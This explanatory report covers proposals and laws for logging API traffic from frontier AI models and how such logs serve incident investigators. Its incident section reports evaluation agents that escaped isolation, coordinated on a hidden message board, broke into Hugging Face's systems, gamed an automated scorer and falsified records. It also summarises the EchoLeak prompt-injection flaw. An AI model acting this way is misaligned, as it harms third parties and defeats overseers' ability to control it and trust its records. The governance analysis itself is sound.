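# Mandatory logging of API traffic from powerful AI models

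## What is recorded when a model is used through an API

An application programming interface (API) lets one organisation's software send requests to a system that another organisation runs. Businesses that build products on large AI models commonly use those models through an API. Their software sends text, images or files over the internet, and the company running the model returns a response. These requests and responses are the API traffic. Mandatory logging is a form of AI regulation that would require developers of powerful models to keep records of this traffic for a fixed time, in some proposals for years, so that investigators could reconstruct an accident or search for misuse.

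Companies already keep some records of API traffic, usually for weeks and mainly to enforce their own usage rules. What a legal duty would add depends on what the records contain and who holds them, and several parties can be involved in producing a single answer. The provider runs the model and answers requests. It is often the developer that trained the model, but it can also be a cloud company. The deployer builds the model into its own product or work, and the user uses that product. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, treats this separation of roles as an issue that never arose in training-stage regulation.

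### From the request to the response

For example, a software firm (the deployer) might sell a wholesaler an accounts assistant that runs on a provider's model. A clerk at the wholesaler asks the assistant to find out why the company paid a supplier twice in March, and to ask for the money back.

The firm's program first sends an API key, a secret string that identifies the firm's account. The provider can record the account, the key, the time and the sender's internet (IP) address. Under the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, Google collects usage details that include authentication details, IP addresses, safety filter triggers and the number of tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) in each prompt and response. These details identify the software firm. The clerk appears in the provider's records only if the firm passes on an identifier or the text happens to include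 the clerk's name. OpenAI also keeps an audit log, separate from the traffic, of administrative events such as changes to users, projects and API keys.

The body of the request specifies the model version and the sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. It also contains the system prompt (standing instructions, here written by the firm), the clerk's question, descriptions of the available tools and any documents that the firm's software has looked up. The provider receives these documents as text within the request, so it has no record of the search that found them or of any documents it did not return.

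Automated classifiers may then check the input, and the provider can store the decision or score from each check. OpenAI, for instance, scans images and files for child sexual abuse material when users upload them. The model may produce a reasoning trace, the intermediate text that precedes its answer or action, before it produces the output. The provider may run separate filters on the output before returning it with a token count and a status code.

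A content log records the text, images, tool calls and other material in the exchange. A metadata log records the circumstances of the exchange: the account, time, model version and size. Filter results have elements of both. OpenAI classes them as metadata derived from content, but a high score from a classifier for weapons questions, for example, reveals a good deal about what the user typed. The distinction matters because several of the privacy arrangements described below protect only content.

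*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the records an accident investigator would need: the prompts, the outside information given to the model, the reasoning traces, the responses and actions, and metadata linking them. It also lists the exact model version, the temperature and the random seed, because without these an investigator may be unable to re-run the request under the same conditions.

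### One task, several calls, several record holders

The accounts assistant is an agent, a program that runs a model in a loop with access to tools until it completes a task. To query a database, the model includes a tool call in its response. A tool call is structured text that names a tool and supplies the inputs, and another program has to carry it out.

Suppose the clerk's task takes three requests. The model responds to the first with a call to the wholesaler's payments database. The firm's software runs the query and sends the resulting rows in a second request. While handling that request, the provider's own servers fetch the supplier's refund terms from the web, and the model responds with a draft email and a call to the firm's email tool. The software sends the email and reports this in a third request, and the model returns a short message for the clerk.

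The provider can log all three exchanges and the web page it fetched. In the usual arrangement, the firm's software resends the whole conversation with each request, so the third request repeats most of the first two. But the provider has only the software's report that the email was sent, and a bug could make that report false.

The firm knows which clerk started the task, which requests belong together and whether a person approved the email before it was sent. It can also log what its scaffolding does, meaning the code that assembles prompts and passes results between the model and tools. If the scaffolding cut the database result from forty rows to two before forwarding it, the provider's log would show only those two rows.

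The tools have their own records. The database may log the query and the credentials used to run it, and the mail server has a record of the delivery. Anthropic warns customers in *API and data retention* that website publishers may keep the addresses fetched and details of the request under their own policies. OpenAI gives a similar warning about outside tool servers that customers connect to its models. When the provider runs the tool, the provider's own rules apply. OpenAI deletes the files in its hosted code-running containers when the container expires, while Anthropic keeps container data for up to 30 days.

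Some facts never reach any of these logs. Ezell and colleagues mention the permissions a user gave the agent, the user's browser settings and the software installed on the user's machine. The record they recommend is much wider than API traffic. Developers and deployers would store inputs and outputs for every component of the system, including the scaffolding, and note the state of each tool (such as the contents of a shopping cart) before, during and after the agent used it.

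When a customer uses a model through a cloud platform, the platform can hold the data alongside the developer or instead of it. Anthropic names Amazon's cloud division, AWS, as the processor of the data when customers use its models through Amazon Bedrock. AWS's *Data retention* describes a setting under which AWS writes no requests or responses to durable storage and shares none with the model's developer. If a logging duty applied only to developers, the developer would have no requests or responses to log for that traffic.

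### The forms a logging duty can take

A legislator does not have to choose between keeping everything and keeping nothing. The main options differ in what survives:

- Full content logging preserves the whole exchange as the provider saw it, and loses only what happened elsewhere, in the deployer's software or the tools.
- A metadata-only log shows who called which model, when and how heavily, but nothing of what they asked or received.
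- Logging flagged traffic keeps the exchanges that a classifier picked out, at the price of every harmful exchange it missed and the ordinary ones that would have given context.
- A random sample gives a fair picture of traffic in bulk and loses most individual events.
- Cryptographic fingerprints let an investigator test whether a text already in hand passed through the system, while the text itself is gone.

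How much a sample loses depends on whether the provider samples requests, sessions or accounts. If it keeps one request in a hundred, chosen independently, the chance that the sample includes at least one of the clerk's three requests is about 3 per cent, and the chance that it includes all three is one in a million. For a misuse campaign of 500 requests, the chance of keeping at least one is above 99 per cent. Sampling whole sessions or accounts would keep related requests together, but the provider has to know which requests are related.

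A fingerprint is usually a hash, a short value computed from a text so that the same text always gives the same value and nobody can reverse the computation. Changing a single comma changes the hash completely. Shingling cuts the text into short overlapping pieces and fingerprints each one, so two nearly identical prompts still share most of their values. Anyone with access to the hashes can still guess short or predictable texts by hashing likely candidates and comparing the results.

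Most of these forms are already in use. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* sets different logging rules for different models. For ordinary Google models, the company may log a customer's prompts once a classifier has detected suspicious activity. For listed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, it logs every prompt and response. For a version of Gemini 4 Argon with looser cybersecurity limits, it may log both prompts and responses and process them into what it calls "anonymized shingles". Under one arrangement for its Decisions API, OpenAI may retain flagged content plus a sample of requests for automated safety review. The technical argument that a provider cannot log selectively is therefore weak. But a selective log might not help an investigator. In the clerk's task, for example, an email sent to the wrong supplier would not trigger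 a misuse filter.

### How long providers keep traffic by default

The retention period is how long a company keeps a record before deleting it. Companies publish their ordinary periods for API customers in their documentation, including Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* and, for developers using Gemini models directly, Google's *Abuse monitoring*.

| Service | Ordinary retention of content | Main exceptions |
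|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs | Longer if the law requires it, or if reasonably necessary to protect the service or others from harm |
| Anthropic API | Deletion within 30 days | Flagged inputs and outputs up to 2 years, classifier scores up to 7 years; longer if the law requires it |
| Google Gemini API | 55 days | Stated purposes include legally required disclosures |
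| Google Cloud, ordinary Google models | No abuse-monitoring log unless a classifier detects suspicious activity | Prompts under investigation up to 90 days; customers with a negotiated master agreement exempt by default |
| Google Cloud, listed Anthropic and OpenAI models | All prompts and responses up to 30 days | Exemption for some approved projects |

What Google keeps depends more on the developer's contract than on the model. Google keeps prompts and outputs for 55 days when a developer calls a Gemini model through the Gemini API, but it may keep no abuse-monitoring log when the developer calls one through Google Cloud.

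Anthropic's two pages on API data retention are hard to reconcile. According to one, the company deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days. According to the other, it does not retain conversation content by default, except for its strongest models, which require 30-day retention. Thirty days is probably the safer figure for an ordinary account, because the console setting that turns on 30-day retention is labelled "standard", and *Data retention practices for Covered Models* tells customers without a special arrangement that the rule for the strongest models changes nothing for them.

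The table also leaves out data that a feature needs to work. OpenAI stores response data from its Responses API for at least 30 days by default, and keeps conversation objects until the customer deletes them. Legal exceptions can extend any of these periods. For example, a court can issue a preservation order, which requires a company to keep records it would otherwise delete.

None of these periods limits what the deployer keeps. Google's *Data logging and sharing* describes a log that belongs to the developer, is separate from Google's abuse monitoring, and runs from the user's request to the model's response. This log is on by default for one of Google's interfaces and will be on by default for another in projects created from 26 October 2026. The equivalent on Google Cloud is off by default and writes requests and responses to a database table the customer chooses, according to Google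 Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. Both are customer-held logs, which are content logs kept on infrastructure the customer controls or under encryption keys the customer controls.

### What zero data retention means

Some business customers negotiate an exemption from the defaults called zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider keeps no prompts or responses once it has processed a request. OpenAI promises this in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), and Anthropic describes its version as no storage "at rest" after the API has returned its response. Each company decides which customers qualify.

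Providers still keep some data under zero data retention (ZDR). This includes metadata, since Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers and OpenAI's audit logs are unaffected. It also includes some content. OpenAI retains images that its scanner marks as possible child sexual abuse material so that a person can review them, and Anthropic may keep the inputs and outputs of a flagged session for up to two years. Some features are not covered by ZDR. A customer with ZDR who submits a batch job to Anthropic gets no error message, and the data is stored for 29 days. On Google Cloud, customers have to turn off or avoid several features individually, and some of these cannot run without storing data. Google keeps queries for up to three days when a model uses Google Search, prompts and output for 30 days when it uses Google Maps, and prompts and session data for seven days when a customer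 uses the Deep Research agent.

Google uses the term "zero data retention" (ZDR) most loosely. Its logs for the Gemini 4 Argon version mentioned above last up to 30 days, but Google Cloud describes them as adhering to ZDR standards for customers with a master agreement, because the logs stay inside the customer's environment and no Google employee may review them. A statute that banned or protected "zero data retention" without defining it would mean different things at different companies.

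### Use that produces no API traffic

Developers also run their models internally. In reinforcement learning, a training method, a model repeatedly attempts similar tasks while software scores the attempts. In a pre-release test, an agent may browse, write code and call tools much as the accounts assistant does. The developer can do all this by running the model directly on its own machines, without a customer, an API key or any request from outside the company.

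A duty that covers "API requests", or what "users" or "customers" send, could miss a developer's internal runs entirely. This gap would come from the legal wording, because developers can record internal runs at least as fully as external ones, and many presumably do for their own research. Some internal use may pass through the same servers as customer traffic and leave the same technical trace, in which case the statute's definition of a user would decide whether the duty covers the record. Ansari, citing earlier legal analysis, reports that the European Union's AI Act applies to systems a company deploys internally, with narrow exceptions, but that nobody has worked out what its obligations require for individual model calls.

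## What laws and proposals require to be kept

Providers chose the retention periods described so far for themselves. Legislators have written retention duties for AI companies too, but most of these concern something other than API traffic. The word "recordkeeping" covers three different kinds of material:

- Safety documents are what a company writes about its own models, such as its plan for managing severe risks, its test results and its auditors' reports.
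- Event logs are the automatic record a system makes of its own operation, such as when it ran, which version ran and when something failed.
- Interaction content is the requests and responses themselves, the material of a content log.

American frontier AI laws deal with safety documents, and the European Union's AI Act adds a duty to keep event logs. A company could keep its safety documents for five years and its event logs for six months and still have no customer prompts from the day before. Requirements to keep the content of AI interactions appear mainly in proposals.

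### Safety documents in American state law

The American pattern goes back to SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill, formally the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have required a developer to keep an unredacted copy of its safety plan for at least as long as the model was available.

California's narrower second attempt, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), it requires certain developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to report some safety incidents. Developers may black out parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets or security. The retention duty in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* applies to those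 parts, which the developer must keep in unredacted form for five years.

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaces the original article with a new one that imposes the same five-year duty as California's law.

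An earlier print of the RAISE bill, New York State Senate S6953-A, would have made large developers keep their safety protocols and audit reports for as long as a model was deployed plus five years. It would also have made them keep enough detail about each test for an outsider to repeat it. The transparency section of the final law contains neither duty, so descriptions of RAISE from 2025 can mislead. The test records would mostly have held prompts from the company's own evaluators, and few from customers.

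New York's financial services regulator can add to the RAISE Act by rule. It may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", according to *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, by the policy-tracking firm MultiState. A rule requiring companies to store their customers' prompts would be hard to justify under that wording.

Of the three states, Illinois requires developers to keep the widest range of documents. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year and keep the unredacted audit report "for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years". The act also has the five-year rule for redacted information. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January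 2027, and the framework and audit duties start a year later.

The Illinois wording is ambiguous about how long a company must keep the auditor's report on its compliance. If "a frontier model" means the model the auditor examined, a company that withdraws that model in June 2030 can discard the report in June 2035. If it means any frontier model, a company that always has one on the market can never discard the report.

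All three states define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. New York and Illinois expressly count later fine-tuning toward that total. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. According to a bill analysis for the California Legislature, amendments raised SB 53's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The five-year rule on redactions applies to any frontier developer that redacts a required publication, but only large ones need the Illinois audit.

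Illinois gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but only to those the company still has. If a provider deleted March's API traffic in April, an auditor who arrives in December cannot inspect it. Illinois and New York both require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and the report needs little more than the date, the reason the event qualifies and a short plain statement. Neither state's incident section requires the developer to stop deleting traffic connected with the incident.

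### The FRONTIER Act bill

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a federal bill dated 22 July 2026 and introduced by Representative Jay Obernolte, would extend the same approach nationally. It keeps the 10^26 cutoff for a frontier model and adds two classes of developer, based on revenue and spending over the preceding 36 months. A large frontier developer has gross revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a very large one, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. The Commerce Department official administering the thresholds could raise them but not lower them.

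A laboratory with $100 million of revenue and $2 billion of spending falls below the states' revenue threshold but would count as large under the bill's spending test. It would have to keep its audit reports while a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterwards, and keep any redacted information for five years.

Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body federally licensed to judge whether the company's risk controls are adequate. The organisation would report at least every six months, and both it and the developer would have to keep each report and the "materials supporting the report" for at least five years.

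This retention clause comes closer than any other in the American texts to covering user interactions. If the verifier reads two thousand API conversations to test the company's misuse filters and relies on them in its findings, those conversations could plausibly count as supporting materials, and two organisations would then hold them for five years. The bill does not define the phrase, so a cautious verifier might keep the conversations while another kept only its notes. Even on the broad reading, the duty covers only material the verifier used.

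The duty to keep supporting materials also looks weakly enforced. The same section of the bill lists the subsections whose violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million a day for a very large developer, and the recordkeeping subsection is not listed. That penalty does apply to breaches of the duty to keep audit reports, which is in another section.

### Event logs under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires logging only for "high-risk" systems. These include tools for recruitment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement (listed in Annex III) and AI that forms part of certain regulated products (Annex I). Selling access to a powerful model does not by itself make the seller subject to these logging rules.

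*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires a high-risk system to be technically capable of recording events automatically over its lifetime, but does not require anyone to store the logs for that long. *Article 19* requires the system's provider to keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26(6) sets the same six-month minimum for deployers, according to *Record Keeping*, a guide by the appliedAI Institute.

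The Act uses "provider" differently from this report so far. In the Act, the provider of a high-risk system is the company that puts the finished system on the market, which may have had no part in training the model. For example, if a software firm sells a CV-screening tool built on another company's model, the software firm is the system provider and the employer who uses the tool is the deployer. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) examines this arrangement and places final responsibility for the high-risk requirements, including record-keeping, on the downstream firm. The model developer takes on these duties only if it also provides the high-risk system.

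The Act requires the downstream firm and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access needed for compliance. The firm can try to negotiate access to the supplier's logs as part of that agreement, but the Act leaves the details to the two companies.

The EU AI Act does not clearly require event logs to contain prompts and responses. Article 12 requires logs of events that help to trace how the system functioned, spot risks and monitor it after sale. A firm could argue that a metadata log with error reports is enough for some systems. For remote biometric identification, the article specifically requires the input data behind each match, which suggests that the drafters named content explicitly where they wanted it logged.

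These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the first substantive amendment to the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes the deferral as the most significant change.

The Omnibus also allows the logging rules to be narrowed for some products. By 2 August 2027 the European Commission must specify where product-safety laws already protect people at least as well as the AI Act, and which of the Act's duties may be reduced as a result. The articles that may be limited include 12 and 19 but not 26, so a deployer's duty to keep logs could remain in full even where the system provider's duty was reduced. The logging articles do not apply directly to another group of products,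 listed in Section B of Annex I.

The Act sets longer retention periods for documents than for logs. According to Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, Article 18 requires system providers to keep technical documentation for ten years, compared with six months for logs. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties and can use a voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, to help show compliance. Signatories to the code keep model documentation for ten years after release and documentation of the relevant data they gather on serious incidents for at least five years. Incident files could well contain conversations, but the code does not require signatories to store everyone's traffic in case an incident happens.

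### General log rules in China and India

Some laws apply to AI companies even though they are not about frontier AI. China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. Under China's 2025 rules on labelling AI-generated content, a provider that supplies content without a visible label at a user's request must keep a record of who received it, also for at least six months. Both duties concern the circumstances of use more than the text of a conversation.

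India's Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, as notified in November 2025, come closer to requiring that content be kept. They require a "data fiduciary", the party that decides why and how to process personal data, to keep that data, associated traffic data and other processing logs for at least one year after the processing, for specified state purposes. Prompts often contain personal data, so the rule, read literally, could cover much of what people type. But when a business calls a model through an API, the data fiduciary will often be the business, with the model's provider acting on its instructions. The rule's effect on API traffic will depend heavily on how it divides the duty to keep these records between them.

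| Law or proposal | Who must keep records | What they must keep | Minimum period | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers that redact safety publications | Unredacted information | 5 years | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers that redact safety publications | Unredacted information | 5 years | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers that redact safety publications | Unredacted information | 5 years | 1 January 2027; framework and audit publications from 2028 |
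| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Audit report | While a frontier model is deployed, plus 5 years | 1 January 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act bill | Large frontier developers | Audit report | While a frontier model is deployed, plus 5 years | Audits due a year after enactment, or later for newly large firms |
| FRONTIER Act bill | Very large frontier developers and their verifiers | Assessment reports and supporting materials | 5 years | Assessments due within a year of the first suitable verifier's licence, or later for newly qualifying firms |
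| EU AI Act, Article 18 | Providers of high-risk systems | Technical documentation | 10 years | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Event logs under their control | 6 months | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| China, Cybersecurity Law | Network operators | Network logs | 6 months | 2017 |
| India, data protection rules | Data fiduciaries | Personal data, traffic data and processing logs | 1 year | In phases after November 2025 |

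None of the duties in the table requires frontier developers to keep the content of all their API traffic for years. The periods of several years apply to safety documents or the material behind them, while the periods for logs are six months or a year. Other laws could still contain an exception, especially rules for a single industry. Under the AI Act, for example, financial institutions keep their AI logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires, and that law may set a longer period.

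### The Bank Secrecy Act as a model

The most developed legal argument for keeping interaction records is modeled on banking law. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires American banks to keep records of customers' identities and transactions, and to report transactions above set thresholds, the best known of which is $10,000 in cash. Regulations under the Act generally require banks to keep these records for five years. The records stay with the bank until an investigator obtains them through legal process.

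de Mello Barreto (2025), in *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, asks whether a similar system could help to catch people who use AI for biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure. The argument starts from the weakness of a simpler rule, a duty to report misuse without any duty to look for it. American law treats child sexual abuse material this way: online services must report what they find but need not search. A company under such a rule can avoid reports by not looking. It can also adopt technology that makes looking impossible, such as models that run on the user's own device.

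A recordkeeping duty would solve part of this problem, because companies could no longer delete the evidence and an investigator with a warrant could obtain it. But a company that never reads its logs would still have nothing to report, so stopping an attack in preparation would also require some form of detection. Recordkeeping also cannot help when the model runs on the user's device and the provider receives no traffic.

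The Supreme Court upheld the Bank Secrecy Act in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). De Mello Barreto draws three design rules from that decision. A logging duty should focus on specific high-risk patterns and leave ordinary use alone. The government should need legal process to see the records. The records should have a clear link to the harm that justifies keeping them, which here is catastrophic misuse.

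AI conversations can reveal far more of a person's inner life than a bank statement, so courts may demand stronger safeguards. The commentary suggests several, though they may prove unnecessary. Automated systems would scan only for predefined indicators, such as attempts to get help with a biological weapon. Companies could not send unflagged conversations to the government in bulk, and they would have to delete collected data after a set period unless a warrant required them to keep it. Police could not use the data to pursue other crimes it revealed, and people could sue if a company or official misused their data.

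An American logging law based on this sketch would be quite different from a requirement to keep everything for years. The sketch leaves open how many years records must be kept and sets no size threshold for the companies it would cover. It is best read as an outline of what might survive in court.

The banking comparison is weaker for choosing what to record. A bank knows the amount of every transfer, so it can apply a dollar threshold automatically. An API request has no field that measures danger, so someone has to build a classifier and set a threshold for suspicion. The comparison is also weaker on identity, because a bank must know who its customer is, while a model provider often knows only the firm that holds the account.

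The sketch is also in some tension with the precedent for reporting child abuse material. In *United States v. Rosenow*, an appeals court relied on companies' freedom not to search their users' data. A law that ordered automated scanning would remove that freedom, so its defenders would need a different argument.

### Choices in drafting an interaction-record duty

Ezell and colleagues designed their record for accident investigators, and it covers much more than the Institute for Law & AI sketch, which is meant to identify malicious users and would discard most ordinary traffic. A legislature that wants to serve both purposes would have to require more record-keeping than the sketch proposes, and most of the records would be less closely connected to any catastrophe.

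A logging statute could borrow the 10^26 threshold that existing laws use to define covered models. New York, Illinois and the federal bill define a frontier developer as whoever trained the model or started training it. That definition suits safety documents, since the company that trained a model is the one that can describe its risks, but it leaves out a cloud platform running someone else's model. A logging statute would probably need to name whoever operates the model as well. The threshold may also become outdated. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature accepted that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

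The retention period needs an upper limit as well as a lower one. A statute that set only a five-year minimum would let a company keep logs for twenty years wherever no other law forbade it. Article 19 of the AI Act sets only a minimum and relies on data protection law to stop companies from keeping logs indefinitely. The Institute for Law & AI sketch requires deletion but states no minimum.

The last choice is what triggers the duty to keep records. Under the AI Act, recording is automatic and continuous, while in the banking-style sketch a suspicious pattern triggers it. Legislators could also copy American law on child abuse material, which since a 2024 amendment has required a company that files a report to preserve the reported content for a year. Short amendments in New York and Illinois could likewise require developers to preserve the relevant traffic when they file their 72-hour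 incident reports. This would save only what the company still holds when it learns of the incident. With a default retention period of 30 days, that excludes records of anything the model did more than a month before.

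## Investigating a safety incident from the logs

Records help only if investigators can use them to answer the questions that come up after an accident. The fullest public test of this so far is the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running an internal cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to exploit a given software flaw and bring back a hidden string, the flag, as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but many of them found a way to leave messages for one another, reached the internet, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July 2026.

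OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) appeared the same day, written by three outsiders who spent six days at the company's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They estimated that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board by 13 July, and that about 700 of these agents had joined the attack.

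The agents worked in OpenAI's internal evaluation environment, so a duty to log customer traffic would have preserved nothing from their side of the incident. The case is still useful for judging a mandate, because the investigators had prompts, tool calls and raw reasoning, which is about as much as any content log could supply. If they could not establish something from those records, investigators working from a log of customer traffic probably could not either.

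### Preserving the records

Steps taken to contain an incident can destroy evidence unless someone copies it first. After an alert on 19 July, OpenAI's responders took several such steps: they stopped the test, shut down programs that the agents had created, disabled 311 repositories that had carried messages and began to rebuild the affected systems. They did copy the files that the agents had left in an account at an outside storage company, and those files soon revealed the link to Hugging Face.

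An earlier clean-up left a larger gap in the evidence. On 5 July OpenAI took a compromised server offline and preserved its storage, and the replacement started the next day with an empty message board. The outside investigators saw only one transcript (the record of one agent's run, with its reasoning, tool calls and results) from before the change. They had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that they weren't missing any critical step between 26 June and 6 July.

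The agents could also have changed the evidence. OpenAI copied the later message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the system that ran it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the board in any way that matters, but they cannot rule it out. This risk is a reason to store logs where the system under investigation cannot write to them.

For ordinary deployments, Ezell and colleagues propose that developers keep complete activity logs for a default period and extend it once an investigation begins. They would allow longer retention from the start where accidents are more likely or more serious, for example when an agent helps with financial decisions or can buy things from a user's account. This retains much less data than keeping everything for years, but it depends on someone noticing the incident before the default period ends. Developers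 would also keep a change log for each model version, describing new training data, learning methods and scaffolding.

Tying log preservation to the incident reports that state laws already require would not fully solve this. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) sets out California's definition of a critical safety incident, which New York has adopted. Three of its four categories require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in could qualify only under the fourth, and a company could reasonably argue that it does not, because the agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer. A duty to preserve logs only after a reportable incident might therefore never have applied.

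### Building a timeline

To build a timeline, investigators need a time for each action and an identifier that connects actions in the same run. The transcripts from the Hugging Face incident had only approximate start and end times for runs that often lasted days. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct the rest within the time and computing power available.

Wijk and colleagues estimated when each step happened by finding moments when an agent learned the time, for instance by running a command that prints the date, and spacing the steps in between evenly. If an agent saw 14:00 at step 200 and 15:00 at step 260, step 230 would get 14:30, although one slow command could make that estimate very inaccurate. OpenAI retrieved exact times for 20 tool calls so that the researchers could check the method, which was accurate in most cases. A provider can avoid this work by recording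 the arrival time of each API request, which requires only a metadata log.

Other gaps were harder to fill. The agents' working environments sometimes reset to an earlier state, which removed the most recent activity from the transcript. The investigators estimated that these resets removed 3 to 4 per cent of the activity of agents that had found the board. One agent came across messages that it had evidently written itself, but its transcript contained no record of sending them. Some transcripts also ended early. Overall, the investigators had records of a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

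At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped simultaneously, including all eleven that the investigators' software had ranked as the main coordinators of the attack. This did more than any other event to wind down the attack, but the roughly 1,300 transcripts don't explain it. The investigators suspect that some outside process killed the runs. The explanation is probably in the computing cluster's records, which a log of model inputs and outputs does not include.

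### Linking actions to agents, accounts and people

Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events on its own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but still did not know which model was behind them. Five days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, OpenAI announced that its models were behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

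On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had preserved and contacted the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials in its own response, and said its investigation had also found the address of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. Making the link required evidence from both companies, and the credentials and network addresses were decisive. A complete archive of model conversations at OpenAI would also have contained those credentials, but someone would have needed a reason to search for them.

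Within OpenAI, the investigators had to work out which agent had written each message. Agents signed their posts with names they had chosen, which the board could not verify. One agent posted under another's name by mistake and set off an action it had not intended. To test how well they could trace authorship, the investigators took 100 random messages and searched the transcripts for the step that had produced each one. They found the exact step for 93 and the probable author for six more.

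That result depended on having nearly all the transcripts. On their first two visits, the investigators had only about 285, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain. This set held only about 30 per cent of the activity related to the attack. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied every ExploitGym run from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the message board, which came to 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set. The investigators first learned from this larger set that agents had successfully falsified some records.

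The first selection is similar to a log of flagged traffic, and it missed most of what happened. A keyword search put together during an emergency is cruder than a tuned classifier, so 30 per cent is not a general estimate. But much of what mattered was planning, tool-building and messages between agents, which a tuned classifier might also miss because they need not look like an intrusion.

A log can also record the correct account but point investigators to the wrong person. One of the agents found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the board. When an agent used such a credential, Hugging Face's records would have shown the account of someone whose only involvement was an exposed key. Similarly, when someone uses a stolen API key, the provider's log identifies the customer who lost it. Investigators then need payment records, network records or a statement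 from the customer to find the person who used the key.

OpenAI ran nearly all of the agents. About 95 per cent of those in the attack used an internal research model, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company also sells. If the agents had used models from several companies, each provider would have logged only part of the planning. Sidhu and colleagues point out that signs of an incident can be spread across cloud providers, downstream developers and applications, and that no single organisation sees them all. When someone runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, on private machines, there is no provider log.

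### Finding the cause

Ezell and colleagues sort possible causes into three groups. They borrow the approach from aviation and other fields where investigators treat an accident as the result of a chain of causes, which may start with an organisation's habits and end with a single mistake.

Suppose the accounts assistant from the first section asks the wrong supplier for a refund. The scaffolding may have dropped the right row of the database result before the model saw it. That would be a system factor, meaning a fault in how developers trained or built the agent. A web page may have contained planted instructions, or the clerk's request may have been unclear, and these are contextual factors. Or the model may have received the right row and misread it, which Ezell and colleagues call a cognitive error. They divide such errors into failures to observe, understand, decide and act. They use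 the label for visible flaws in behaviour and do not claim that agents think as people do.

| Possible cause | Records that help to test it |
|---|---|
| System factors | System prompts, logs of the scaffolding, system documentation, change logs |
| Contextual factors | User prompts, outside information given to the model, tool versions, tool errors, the state of each tool |
| All three groups, including cognitive errors | Reasoning traces, responses and actions, metadata such as times and identifiers |

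In many incidents, a content log at the provider would hold most of the information in the last two rows and little of that in the first. One example from Ezell and colleagues is EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data without any action by the user. The public advisories don't show whether the model mistook the hidden text for a request from its user, or recognised that it came from someone else and complied anyway. A log of the email as the model received it, along with the model's reasoning trace, would help investigators tell which happened.

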